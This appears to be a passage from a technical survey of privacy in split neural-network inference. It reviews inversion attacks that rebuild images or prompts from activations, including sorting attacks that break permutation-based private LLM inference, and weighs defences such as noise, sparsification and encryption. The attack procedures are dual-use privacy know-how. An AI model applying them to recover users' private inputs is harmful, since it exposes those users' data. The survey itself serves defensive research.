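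Moving the cut creates another gap in the protection, since noise made for layer 3's output doesn't fit layer 10's. Even if a device reused the same noise whenever it used a given cut, the attacker would still get one independent reading per cut. The device could avoid this by adding noise once, at the shallowest permitted cut, storing the noisy result, and computing every deeper activation from it. By the data processing inequality, all the messages together could then reveal no more than that one noisy activation. The noise would pass through more layers before reaching the classifier, and the effect on accuracy would need testing.

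### One setting per cut, for defender and attacker

A defence tuned for one cut may not suit another. *P3SL* (2025) tested this in split training with VGG16 and ten possible cuts. Images rebuilt from shallower cuts were closer to the originals, so the device needed more noise at those cuts to get the same protection. The paper concludes that each cut needs its own minimum noise. A system that moves the cut must therefore change the noise at the same moment. If the noise changed even one message late when the cut moved to a shallower layer, the device would send a shallow activation with the lighter noise meant for a deeper cut.

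The attacker has a similar burden. An inversion network learns to undo a particular set of layers, so several cuts may require several networks. This is a small obstacle for an outsider, because Ren and colleagues' attack could work with as few as 128 training pairs, and an attacker with their own copy of the app could slow down its connection to make it use each cut.

A server that has the weights does not need to train a separate inversion network for each cut. It can use an optimisation attack, which needs no training and works on an activation from any cut. It could also run every shallower activation forward to the deepest cut and train a single inversion network there, although this would lose some detail.

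### More machines, more observers

When several machines are available, the software picks a route as well as a cut. *Learning the Optimal Path and DNN Partition for Collaborative Edge Inference* (Huang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) counts the computation on each machine and the transmission over every link in the total time, including links between machines that only forward data. The forwarding machines may also see activations unless the device and the next computing machine encrypt the traffic between them.

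Their device doesn't know at first how fast the machines and links are, so it learns by trying them. Each trial uses a real task, so machines the device later rejects as too slow may already have received a user's activations. However, loading layers onto new machines takes time, so the algorithm keeps the same route for blocks of tasks. With its theoretical limit on switching costs, the number of switches grows roughly as the cube root of the number of tasks. Although this limit is meant to save time, it should also slow the growth in the number of machines that see activations.

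The risk of reaching a hostile machine rises quickly with the number of machines used. If 5% of volunteer machines are hostile and the software picks five at random, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. After 20 requests with a new random set of five each time, it is over 99%. For a user who keeps the same five machines, it stays at 23%.

The prompt attack by Qu and colleagues worked almost equally well from every position in chains of three to five machines, so a hostile machine late in the chain is still dangerous. Even if all the machines collude, they can't learn more about a prompt than the first exposed activation reveals. A longer or changing chain does harm mainly by letting more people see the activations.

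### Planners that rule out revealing cuts

The least strict way to add privacy to the formula is to treat leakage as another quantity to minimise. Wang and colleagues multiply the SSIM at the chosen cut by the amount of data and by a weight for how much the user cares about privacy. Their software learns by trial and error to minimise the long-run average of this leakage measure and energy use, while keeping the average delay below a limit. They set no limit on leakage. During training, the penalty for delay rises whenever the average delay is too high, which pushes the software towards faster cuts even if they are more revealing.

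A hard limit suits a user with one very sensitive picture much better. *Predictive Rolling-Horizon Optimization for Commitment-Aware Model-Parallel Inference under Spatio-Temporal Edge Dynamics* (2026) allows only cuts whose SSIM stays below a maximum set for the task. *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for evaluating data offered for sale, tries to rebuild images from each candidate cut and accepts a cut only if the SSIM is below 0.3. None of the three VGG16 cuts that Wang and colleagues illustrate would meet PrivaDE's limit.

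Suppose the invented network's SSIM is 0.9 at the shallow cut and 0.4 at the deep one. A limit of 0.5 would require the deep cut at all times. The user would wait 66 ms instead of 52 on the fast connection and no longer than before on the slow one, which is a small sacrifice if the device has enough battery.

These limits depend on the attack that produced the SSIM, because SSIM can be calculated only after someone has rebuilt the image. Wang and colleagues are therefore wrong to call it attacker-agnostic in this setting. For instance, a planner with a limit of 0.7 would have accepted a cut after the fourth convolution of the small CIFAR-10 network based on the 2019 inversion network's score, but should reject it based on the score of the newer DIA attack. Both Wang and colleagues' planner and the one with the hard limit also use a single leakage value for each cut, so an unusually simple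 picture could leak more than the limit allows.

*Joint Partitioning and Placement of Foundation Models for Real-Time Edge AI* (2025) uses a simpler approach, in which software can move most blocks of a large model between machines but always keeps blocks that handle private data on trusted ones. According to the paper, this keeps sensitive data within a trusted domain. However, the last trusted block still sends its output to the next machine, and if that machine is untrusted, the attacks on hidden states apply. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* similarly concludes that moving the cut during training can reduce exposure but rarely gives complete or provable privacy by itself.

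### A planner that encrypts what it sends

If nobody outside the device can read the activation, the depth of the cut no longer affects the user's privacy. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (Li, Zhang and Au, 2026) builds a planner on this idea. The device runs the first layers normally, encrypts the activation and keeps the key. A nearby edge server and then a cloud server run the remaining layers using fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The device then decrypts the final scores. Even if the two servers collude, they hold only encrypted data.

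Before any pictures arrive, the planner estimates the time for each pair of cuts and chooses once where the device stops and where the edge server hands over to the cloud. For VGG16, it had the device run the first two of five convolution blocks and the edge server run one more convolution. This plan took 1,033 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 pictures enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Li and colleagues estimate that running the whole network encrypted in the cloud would take 13,357 seconds. The encrypted plan was 88.53% accurate, the same as that network running unencrypted, but ordinary VGG16 scored 93.40%. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from replacing ReLU, which this kind of encryption can't compute directly, with a simple polynomial.

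The planner chose the same two cuts at all nine bandwidth combinations tested, despite the word "adaptive" in the paper's title. Communication took less than one of the 1,033 seconds, so a faster connection could hardly change the choice. One of the cuts moved only when the edge server became as fast as the cloud at encrypted computation. The scheme therefore avoids the problem of a faster network leading to a more revealing cut, partly because encrypted computation is so slow that network speed barely matters. The servers still know which layers they run, and an observer can still see the timing and size of the messages.

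To protect the provider, Li and colleagues also limit the device to 0.3% of the model's parameters. The first two blocks contain 0.194%, and adding the next convolution would raise this to 0.414%, so the device could not go deeper. The device was a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small and cheap computer, and it ran its share in 0.66 seconds. That share is about 30% of the network's arithmetic, so at the same speed the Pi could run all of VGG16 unencrypted in a little over two seconds without sending any data. In this test, the user waits 17 minutes because the rest of the model is kept from them.

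## Do defences that alter the activation hold up?

Before sending an activation, a device can add noise to it, delete some of its numbers, or pass it through layers trained to remove private detail. The server then runs its ordinary layers on the result, so these defences need far less computation than running the model on encrypted data. But the server still has to reach the right answer from the altered activation, and an attacker can study altered activations as easily as ordinary ones.

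A defence can look much stronger than it is if it is tested against an attack that hasn't been adapted to it. An inversion network trained on ordinary activations will usually fail on noisy ones, because its training data included none. A server operator who can query the defended layers could adapt the attack by training the network on their output instead. Someone who knows how the defence works can adapt the attack further by redesigning it.

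### Adding noise

*Shredder* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to choose the noise well. Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *InfoDecom*, summarise its training objective as minimising

classification loss − α · |noise|

The first term of the loss rises when the classifier makes mistakes, and the second lowers the loss as the noise grows. Training therefore increases the noise as far as possible without hurting accuracy too much, and α sets the balance between noise and accuracy. This doesn't guarantee anything about the attacker's error, because adding large noise to activation values that the attacker doesn't need gives little protection.

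Early activations also contain redundant information, which helps an attacker remove noise. The toy layer that turned (2, 1) into (2, 1, 3) sent both inputs and their sum, so an attacker with noisy copies of all three numbers can estimate the inputs better than with the first two alone. *How Breakable Is Privacy* likens an inversion network trained on noisy activations to a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore clean data from corrupted copies. It estimates that noise and random deletion typically reduce accuracy by about 10%.

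For language models, Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024) proposed *Split-and-Denoise*. The user's device looks up each token's vector, adds noise and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest of the model. The noise damages the server's output, so a small model on the device corrects it using the original prompt and the exact noise, neither of which the server has. The noise gives a form of metric differential privacy, so it mainly hides differences between similar words. If the noise is strong enough to hide the prompt completely, the server's output contains nothing useful to repair.

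### Sending fewer numbers

Deleting most of an activation saves bandwidth and might also reveal less about the input. If the activation is (0, 5, 1, 7) and the device keeps the two largest numbers, it must send the values 5 and 7 along with their positions, second and fourth. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, tested which part of this message reveals the picture.

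They cut ResNet-18 after the second of its four stages and kept the largest 5% of the activation values. They trained a separate inversion network for each kind of message, so each attack was adapted to the messages it had to invert. The accuracy and SSIM columns below are for small natural photographs. The last column shows how often a face-recognition system matched a rebuilt picture of a celebrity's face to the right person out of 211. Random guessing would succeed 0.47% of the time.

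| What the device sends | Classifier accuracy | SSIM of rebuilt picture | Right person identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53.1% | 0.559 | 38.4% |
| Largest 5%, values and positions | 52.2% | 0.435 | 24.9% |
| Largest 5%, positions only | 49.8% | 0.428 | 24.5% |
| Same values at random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 | 1.1% |
| Random positions, no values | 15.5% | 0.142 | 0.6% |

Nearly all the leakage came from the positions. This makes sense because each position belongs to one filter at one place in the picture, so a list of the strongest positions roughly shows where the edges and textures are. The list needs less than a third of a bit per number in the activation, compared with 16 bits for the number itself. In a stricter test, the inversion network was trained without pictures of the people it attacked, and the positions alone were still enough to identify the right person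 20.8% of the time.

The study also shows that the choice of attack can change the result of a test. An optimisation attack with full knowledge of the device's weights reached an SSIM of only 0.076 on the faces when given positions alone, while the trained inversion network reached 0.751 on the same messages. Hoefler and colleagues found that 100 training pictures were enough for the trained network to beat the optimisation attack on the natural photographs.

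To protect the positions, the device can shuffle them at random for each picture, but then the server can't use the values either, and accuracy falls to 16%. It can instead always send the same positions, which then reveal nothing, but the real values still leak.

### Training layers to drop private detail

Another approach is to retrain the network so that f1 keeps what the classifier needs and little else. NoPeek, from 2020, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

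α · (distance correlation between input and activation) + classification loss

The penalty pushes the activation to correlate less with the picture. Adversarial training replaces this measure with a simulated attacker, an inversion network that learns to rebuild pictures while f1 learns to make it fail. The classifier learns alongside them. DISCO chooses which of the activation's feature maps to blank out for each picture.

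Xia and colleagues build their method, conditional entropy maximisation, on the same bell-shaped clusters they use to estimate leakage, ideally with one cluster per class. The distance between clusters tells the server which class a picture belongs to. The spread within a cluster mostly carries details of the individual picture, so training tries to shrink it:

1. At the start of each pass through the training data, run all the pictures through f1, add noise and fit a set of bell-shaped clusters to the results.
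2. For each batch, assign every activation to its nearest cluster and update the cluster's weight and spread.
3. Add a penalty for the spread to the loss of whichever defence the developer already uses.

For a cluster with weight π, spread Σ and noise Σₙ, the penalty is

π · (−ln π + ½ ln(|Σ + Σₙ| / |Σₙ|))

The vertical bars are determinants, which measure volume. In one dimension with a noise variance of 1, a cluster variance of 3 gives ½ ln 4, or 0.69. Shrinking the cluster variance to 0.5 lowers this to 0.20. Ideally, the noise would be much larger than the spread within each cluster but much smaller than the distance between clusters, so that it hides individual pictures without confusing the classes.

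Xia and colleagues report that adding the penalty to existing defences improved their robustness by an average of 12.9% to 48.2%, with no loss of accuracy. If those are gains in mean squared error, the measure their theorem uses, they lower the attacker's PSNR by only 0.5 to 1.7 decibels, which would help a good defence but not make a poor one effective.

*How Breakable Is Privacy* proposes SiftFunnel, which combines several such penalties, including distance correlation and one that pushes most of the activation's values towards zero. It also narrows the device's layers like a funnel, which makes the device's part of the network almost 20 times lighter. The paper reports about 30% (roughly 1.1 decibels) more reconstruction error than the best earlier defence, with an average accuracy loss of 3%.

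InfoDecom removes information from the picture before it reaches the network. It converts each 8-by-8-pixel block into 64 frequency coefficients, as JPEG compression does. The device discards the low-frequency coefficients, which describe the broad areas of light and colour that matter most to a human viewer. Training includes a penalty that makes the activations of different pictures more similar. The device then adds enough noise to reach a chosen FSInfo, the leakage score from the same research group.

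With ResNet-18 cut after its first convolution, Deng and colleagues varied the number of coefficients that the device kept for CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Coefficients kept (of 64) | Accuracy | Attacker's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 73.3% | 0.084 |
| 41 | 69.1% | 0.150 |
| 32 | 36.5% | 0.234 |
| 18 | 10.0% | 0.249 |

In the last row, the classifier does no better than random guessing among ten classes, and the attacker's error of 0.249 is about what it would get by always guessing the average picture. At the standard setting of 54, the attacker's error is only a third of that, and accuracy is already far below the 93% that a ResNet-18 reached on the same pictures with negligible noise in Maeng and colleagues' experiments.

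The noise that supplies InfoDecom's guarantee contributed very little to this measured protection, since removing it only lowered the attacker's error from 0.0843 to 0.0826. Discarding coefficients helped much more, because it let the network reach the same FSInfo with less noise. Without that step, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.7% at about the same attacker's error. The tests used only one attack, a 2019-style inversion network, and the guarantee covers only unbiased attackers.

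### Fitting more layers on the device

In *PATROL*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) try to make a deep cut practical on a weak device. Their example is a surveillance system that recognises the same vehicle in pictures from different cameras. The server needs to recognise the car, but an attacker might want to see the driver. An image reconstructed from the activation after two blocks of ResNet-18 revealed the driver, but one reconstructed after four blocks did not.

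PATROL shrinks the blocks so that four take up about as much space as two. It attaches a trainable scaling factor to each channel or block, penalises large factors during training, and then removes the channels and blocks whose factors are close to zero. Adversarial training runs at the same time, against a simulated attacker that is retrained every ten passes through the data.

The other ingredient is a limit on how strongly each block reacts to small changes in its input. If f1 stretches no distance by more than a factor k, then

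‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≥ ‖f1(x₁) − f1(x₂)‖ / k

With a small k, a small error in matching the activation can cause a large error in the reconstructed image. But an attacker who matches the activation exactly has no error to enlarge, so this ingredient should work best alongside noise or rounding, or against an inversion network that is already imprecise.

On one vehicle dataset, PATROL shrank the device part by 66.7% and reduced accuracy by 3.1%, while the attack's PSNR fell by 11.9% and its SSIM by 10.9%. On another, the device part shrank by about 92%, accuracy fell by 12.7%, PSNR by 21.5% and SSIM by 20.1%. The attacker can query the system and knows the training data, but not the weights. The aim was to make the driver unrecognisable, and a 10% to 20% fall in SSIM doesn't establish that.

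### Hiding which network is in use

In a defence called Ensembler, the server runs several versions of f2 on the activation and returns every result. The device combines only some of the results and keeps secret which ones. To train a surrogate for the device's layers, as in the query-free attack of 2019, the server must guess which versions to train it against.

With ten versions there are 1,023 possible combinations, which makes the attack inconvenient but not impossible, and the server has to run ten networks instead of one. Keeping the combination secret protects only against attackers who need a surrogate. An attacker who can run pictures through the device's layers can train an inversion network on the resulting pairs of pictures and activations without knowing anything about the server's versions.

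### Disturbing the directions that matter most

Random noise is inefficient because much of it falls on outputs where it barely affects the attacker's estimate. In the earlier two-pixel example, the device multiplied the first pixel by 10 and the second by 0.1. An error of 1 in the first output shifts the attacker's estimate of the first pixel by only 0.1, but the same error in the second output shifts the estimate of the second pixel by 10. A defender with a limited amount of noise would do better to add it all to the second output.

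Fan and Wang apply this idea to language models. Their perturbation amplification factor is the measure of error growth that they also used to explain why ActInv succeeds. For a layer with Jacobian J, they define it as the average over random errors of

Σᵢ | ‖J‖ · cos θᵢ / √(σᵢ + 1) |

Here σᵢ measures how strongly the layer transmits direction i, and θᵢ is the angle between the traced-back error and that direction. In one attention layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the factor was about 0.9 for random errors and 2.4 for the most damaging error.

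The formula as printed doesn't correctly measure how much an output error changes when traced back to a layer's input. If the layer multiplies one number by 0.1, the error grows tenfold, but the formula gives about 0.1. If the layer multiplies by 10, the error shrinks to a tenth, but the formula gives about 1. This may explain why the correlations in Fan and Wang's check of the idea had the wrong sign.

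Their defence, PriPert, doesn't depend on that formula. It searches for the change to the activation, within a size limit, that would move the reconstructed input furthest. The version that worked best uses gradients to decide which numbers in the activation to keep and sets the rest to zero, without adding noise. The table compares it with simply zeroing the smallest numbers, using Qwen3-30B on general questions. The attack is ActInv, and GPT-4o rated the accuracy and completeness of the model's answers from 0 to 4.

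| Share zeroed | Tokens correct, smallest zeroed | Answer rating | Tokens correct, PriPert | Answer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 3.51 | 92.7% | 3.75 |
| 30% | 99.1% | 2.73 | 74.0% | 3.33 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 1.95 | 47.8% | 2.73 |
| 70% | 82.9% | 1.78 | 26.3% | 2.46 |
| 90% | 45.8% | 1.47 | 19.5% | 2.17 |

PriPert was clearly better than ordinary zeroing at every level, but at 50%, the setting Fan and Wang favour, the attacker still got nearly half the tokens right and the answer rating was one point lower than at 10%. The device also needs 4.4 seconds of processing per thousand tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with about 1 second for plain noise. Protecting only important tokens, such as names, reduced PriPert's time to about 1.2 seconds.

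A more serious doubt is whether ActInv is an adaptive attack, as Fan and Wang argue. They say it ignores zeroed entries because it compares activations by angle, but this is only partly true, since a candidate input's values at those entries still affect the angle. Suppose the true activation is (3, 4) and the device zeroes the first number and sends (0, 4). The cosine similarity between the true activation and the message is 0.8, while a wrong input that produced (0, 4) would score 1. The search therefore moves away from the true input. An attacker who compared only the numbers that weren't zeroed would find that the true input matches exactly.

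A simple test of PriPert would be to run SipIt, which tries real tokens one at a time, and compare only the numbers that were not zeroed. Half of a vector with thousands of numbers should still be enough to identify one token. Fan and Wang tested SipIt against Gaussian noise, where it scored 90.6%, but not against PriPert. They tested Qu and colleagues' attack, which also tries real tokens, against both ordinary zeroing, where it scored 95.6%, and PriPert, where it scored 46.1%. They don't say whether that attack skipped the zeroed positions.

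They also prove a minimum reconstruction error that they describe as independent of the attacker's strategy. The proof is about the input that would reproduce the altered activation exactly. But an attacker who tests real tokens can pick the right word without an exact match, as in the earlier three-word example.

PriPert may share the weakness that Hoefler and colleagues found in image networks. The numbers it keeps depend on the prompt, so the pattern of zeros could itself help to identify the text. Fan and Wang did not test this.

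### Stronger attacks on the same defences

Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems*, carried out the first systematic test of such defences. They attacked adversarial training, Laplace noise and dropout, which zeroes values at random. The networks under attack had trained with the defence switched on, so that they could tolerate it. The attacker could query the defended layers and had pictures similar to the victim's:

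1. Train a shadow model, a copy of the victim's network without any defence, on the attacker's own pictures.
2. Run the same pictures through the victim's defended layers and the shadow model's undefended ones.
3. Train a "feature distiller" to turn each defended activation into its undefended counterpart.
4. Train an inversion network on the distiller's output, adjusting the two together.

For comparison, they used the 2019 inversion network, trained directly on defended activations. Both attacks were therefore adapted to the defences, but only the new one also learned what undefended activations look like. The table gives the SSIM of celebrity faces rebuilt from the activations of ResNet-50's second block. Without a defence, the 2019 attack scored 0.785.

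| Defence | 2019 inversion network | With feature distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.370 | 0.618 |
| Laplace noise | 0.289 | 0.500 |
| Dropout, 90% of values | 0.416 | 0.591 |

The stronger attack changed which defence looked best. On CIFAR-10, with a cut after VGG-16's first block, adversarial training and dropout each had a setting that left the classifier about 80% accurate. Against the 2019 attack, adversarial training seemed safer, with an SSIM of 0.457 compared with 0.537 for dropout. Against the distiller, it was slightly worse, at 0.678 compared with 0.653. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned partly to defeat a particular kind of attacker.

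The attacker didn't need to know the victim's architecture. Shadow models based on VGG-13 and ResNet-18 worked as well as one that shared it, although all the shadow models were mediocre classifiers.

The new attack improved reconstruction much less at deep cuts. After ResNet-50's final pooling layer, it raised the SSIM against adversarial training only from 0.405 to 0.420. On CIFAR-10, strong Laplace noise after VGG-16's third block kept the SSIM at 0.149, compared with 0.397 without a defence. Accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 86.0% under the weakest noise. This is the study's most encouraging result, and it supports Yang and colleagues' suggestion to combine a deep cut with a strong defence. However, neither of their attacks used a pretrained image generator.

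Qiu and colleagues tested their attack against three defences at their shallowest cut in ResNet-18. The attack has no step designed for a particular defence, but it uses the device's weights, so its search runs through the defended layers automatically. The SSIM of its reconstructions was 0.945 without a defence, 0.929 against a defence based on Siamese networks, 0.922 against DISCO and 0.785 against NoPeek. DISCO was blanking out only a tenth of the feature maps, which is a weak setting. The paper gives no classifier accuracy for the defended networks, so it doesn't show how much NoPeek reduced accuracy.

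Perera and colleagues ran a more informative test in 2026. They applied DISCO to ConvNeXt, set to remove 40% of the maps. In a separate test, they compressed the activation very heavily with JPEG, which many systems might use anyway to save bandwidth. In both cases, they retrained every attack on the altered activations. The last column shows how closely object outlines in the rebuilt pictures match those in the originals.

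| What the device sends | Classifier accuracy | PSNR | LPIPS | Agreement on outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 86.4% | 20.8 | 0.171 | 65.9% |
| DISCO | 84.4% | 18.7 | 0.227 | 60.2% |
| JPEG | 85.6% | 16.8 | 0.353 | 37.7% |

DISCO reduced accuracy by two points and left most of the useful content in the activation. JPEG compression, which wasn't designed as a defence, reduced accuracy less and hindered the attacker more. Perera and colleagues tried only one strength of each, so this doesn't show that compression is always better, but a dedicated defence should at least beat the compression that a system would use anyway.

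The results also show how a weak attack makes a defence look more effective than it is. The alignment stage of FIA-Flow, run without the generator, reached 22.0% agreement on DISCO's activations and only 7.4% on the compressed ones. A developer who tested with only this stage would have concluded that both methods worked well.

### What the server needs to know

All these defences must let through the information the server needs to compute the right answer. For a classifier this is very little, since identifying one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A perfect defence would send nothing more. Xia and colleagues describe this ideal case, in which every picture of a class produces the same activation.

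A device that could send only the details that determine the class would have already worked out the answer and would not need the server. Partitioning exists because the device can run only a few layers, and after a few layers the network hasn't yet separated those details from the rest, so the server needs both. Noise and deletion therefore damage useful details along with private ones. Defences work best when the cut is deep, because the device has then done much of the separation.

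When the server's answer contains private information, altering the activation cannot hide that information from the server. If the network's task is to recognise a person, a server that gets the right answer has identified them. Language models have this problem more generally. A user who asks for a polished version of a letter expects to get the names, dates and medical details back, and a server that writes that text correctly has those details, whatever the device did to the activation. Split-and-Denoise tries to avoid this by finishing the answer on the device, which works only as far as a small local model can make up for the information the server lacked.

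The table sets out the evidence for each defence. An attack marked "adapted" trained on the altered activations or searched through the defended layers.

| Defence | Guarantee or evidence | Accuracy cost | Strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise, as in Shredder | Evidence only | Typically about 10% | Yang and colleagues: SSIM 0.50 on faces, 0.785 undefended (adapted) |
| Split-and-Denoise | Metric differential privacy for each token vector | Depends on the noise | Not among the defences Fan and Wang tested |
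| Keeping the largest 5% | Saves bandwidth; no guarantee | 0.9 points | Hoefler and colleagues: SSIM 0.435, 0.559 undefended (adapted) |
| Adversarial training | Evidence only | 76.5% accuracy at the strongest setting, 83.1% at the weakest | Yang and colleagues: SSIM 0.62 on faces, 0.785 undefended (adapted) |
| NoPeek | Evidence only | Not given in the attack study | Qiu and colleagues: SSIM 0.785, 0.945 undefended (adapted) |
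| DISCO | Evidence only | 2.0 points | Perera and colleagues: LPIPS 0.227, 0.171 undefended (adapted) |
| Conditional entropy maximisation | Error limit that needs the unknown H(X); average gains of 12.9% to 48.2% | None reported | Xia and colleagues' own tests |
| SiftFunnel | About 30% more reconstruction error | 3% on average | Its own paper's tests |
| InfoDecom | Error limit for unbiased attackers | 73.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Deng and colleagues: 2019-style inversion network |
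| PATROL | Attack's SSIM lower by 10.9% to 20.1% | 3.1% to 12.7% | Ding and colleagues' own tests |
| Ensembler | Secret choice among server networks | Several times the server's work | An attacker with query access should bypass the secret |
| PriPert, half the numbers zeroed | Error limit only for attackers who invert the altered activation exactly | Answer rating 2.73 out of 4, or 3.75 with 10% zeroed | Fan and Wang: ActInv got 48% of tokens right (only partly adapted) |

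## Which defences keep the activation out of sight, and what do they cost?

A device can try to let the server compute without ever holding a readable copy of the activation. It can encrypt the activation, split it across several machines, or send it to hardware that the server's owner can't look inside. It can also run both ends of the network itself and leave the server the middle, where activations may be hard to interpret. Each option requires the user to trust someone or something, and the added time ranges from almost nothing to hours per answer.

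### Computing on secret shares and encrypted numbers

Suppose an activation contains the number 2. With secret sharing, the device picks a random number, say 7, and sends 7 to one server and −5 to another. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so each share looks completely random to the server that holds it.

The servers can compute a linear layer without exchanging any messages. If the weight is 3, each server multiplies its own share by 3, and the results, 21 and −15, add up to 6, the right answer.

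Attention is harder because it multiplies two secret numbers, x and y. For this, the servers hold shares of random numbers a and b and of their product c, all prepared beforehand. They reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which gives nothing away because a and b are random, and use

xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b)

Each server can compute its share of the right-hand side alone, so one exchange of messages is enough. The same method also hides the weights if the provider splits them into shares.

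Nonlinear functions are the main difficulty in computing on shares. For example, a ReLU applied to −2 should give 0, but if the shares are 5 and −7 and each server applies the ReLU to its own share, the results are 5 and 0, which add up to 5. Neither share reveals whether the total is negative, so the servers must either run a longer protocol with many messages or replace the function with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications.

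Homomorphic encryption, which Li and colleagues' planner used, needs only one server, because that server can add and multiply encrypted numbers. Multiplying by known weights takes fairly little computation. But the server can perform only a limited number of successive multiplications on an encrypted number before it must refresh it, which is slow, and the polynomials that approximate nonlinear functions reach that limit quickly. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) describe this as a reversal of ordinary inference, because the nonlinear steps dominate the workload instead of matrix multiplication.

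With homomorphic encryption, the user's privacy depends only on the encryption, while secret sharing also requires that the servers don't pool their shares. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues examined, 55 assume that everyone follows the protocol. The parties can usually still see the length of the prompt and the volume of traffic.

Cryptographic inference is now almost practical for small models. *FuseFSS* (2026) splits the work between two servers and runs BERT-base, a text classifier with about 110 million parameters, on a 128-token input in 3.36 seconds over a local network and 9.94 seconds over a wide-area one. These times exclude preparing the keys in advance. *MOAI* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption and takes 2.36 minutes per input on a GPU for a 12-layer BERT. That is an average over 256 inputs, so it doesn't show how long a single input would take.

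Chat-sized models are much slower. Das and colleagues collected published overheads per generated token for four systems, SIGMA, PUMA, BumbleBee and NEXUS, and projected them to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| System | Arrangement | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Traffic per token | Projected time at 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers, plus a dealer that prepares keys | 23 to 38 seconds | 12 to 19 GB, plus 255 to 419 GB of keys | 115 seconds |
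| PUMA | Three servers on a 20 Gbit/s network | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Device and one server | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS | One server, homomorphic encryption, four GPUs | 52 seconds in a batch of 32, about 28 minutes alone | Not given | 7.6 minutes in a batch, about 4 hours alone |

An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token. At PUMA's speed, a 200-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter model would take nine hours. SIGMA's time is the shortest reported, but it excludes delivering the keys, which would take four to six minutes at 9.4 Gbit/s.

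The table can't be used to rank the systems. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among their 62 systems shared enough assumptions for a direct comparison. The largest conventional model run this way has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, and larger demonstrations either encrypt only part of the model or activate only a fraction of it for each token.

### Shuffled activations

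Several groups tried to speed up the nonlinear step by showing one party the real numbers in a random order. A ReLU acts on each number separately, so applying it to a shuffled list gives the right results in the same shuffled order, and the other parties can undo the shuffle. *PermLLM* (2024) reached 3 seconds per token this way on ChatGLM-6B, a model with about six billion parameters, but noted that its security assumption was non-standard.

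*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can defeat shuffling without guessing the order. Shuffling had been considered safe because a vector of 4,096 numbers has so many possible orders that the count is about 13,000 digits long. But if the true activation is (2, 1, 3) and the attacker sees (3, 1, 2), sorting either list gives (1, 2, 3), and the sorted values are still distinctive enough to identify the token.

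Some schemes also shuffle the tokens. This doesn't help either, because in a causal model exactly one vector depends on the first token alone. The attack works like SipIt and needs the same weights, but it compares each candidate's sorted vector with every unmatched observed vector instead of only the next one.

The matching has to tolerate small differences because GPUs don't always round in the same way. The attacker uses a language model to try the most likely next tokens first, which cuts the average search from half the vocabulary to about 100 candidates. Recovering a 50-token prompt then takes around two minutes without shuffling.

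The team's longer paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), tests the attack on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens with Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With both the numbers and the tokens shuffled, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of prompts without error, at layers from 1 to 26. Thomas and colleagues conclude that it breaks PermLLM and two other schemes, STIP and Centaur.

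STIP and Centaur both came with a theoretical argument for their security. *CENTAUR* (2024) argues that the shuffled state leaks less than a one-number summary of the input would, as measured by distance correlation. But one number can be enough to identify the input when it must come from a fixed list, as in the earlier three-word example.

Both schemes also hide the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors, so the server can't immediately test candidates. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models reuse this table at the output, where the server has a shuffled copy. If a model doesn't reuse the table, the server can build a list of token vectors by watching many users' requests.

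### Giving each server only some of the pieces

*Cascade* (Thomas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme that gives each machine the hidden states for only some token positions. Suppose a prompt has 12 tokens and one machine receives only the vectors at positions 3, 5 and 10. These carry no direct information about tokens 11 and 12, because a vector doesn't depend on later tokens. The machine's operator could in principle recover the first ten tokens, but without the vectors for positions 1 and 2, they would have to guess the first three tokens together. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000, that means about 17 million billion combinations.

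That number overstates the difficulty, since most combinations are nonsense and a language model can rank the rest. If about 100 candidates per position were enough, a gap of three positions would need only a million tries. Thomas and colleagues therefore claim security against this attack only for certain ways of dividing the positions. Cascade also resisted the trained attacks they tested, which try to turn hidden states back into text.

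Cascade is up to 100 times faster than secret sharing and sends over 150 times less data. Its protection is statistical, with no cryptographic proof, and it assumes that the machines don't collude. If enough of them do, they can reconstruct all the hidden states, and every participant already has the weights. Cascade would be a poor choice for a volunteer network, where one person can register many machines.

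PrivDFS, described in *From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), applies a similar idea to images. The device runs one convolution, blurs, mixes and shuffles the result, adds noise, and divides it into three shares. Each of three servers runs its own ResNet-18 on one share and returns a partial answer, and a small network on the device combines the answers. On CIFAR-10, each server's answer alone was right 8.5% to 10.8% of the time, about the same as chance, while the combined answer was right 92.5% of the time.

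A diffusion-based attack on ordinary split inference reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.952. With one PrivDFS share from the same shallow cut, the attack reached 0.432 on CIFAR-10 and 0.129 on celebrity faces. An attacker holding three of six shares did barely better. Under PrivDFS, the device performs about 3 million operations per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 207 million for a single-server cut deep enough to give similar protection.

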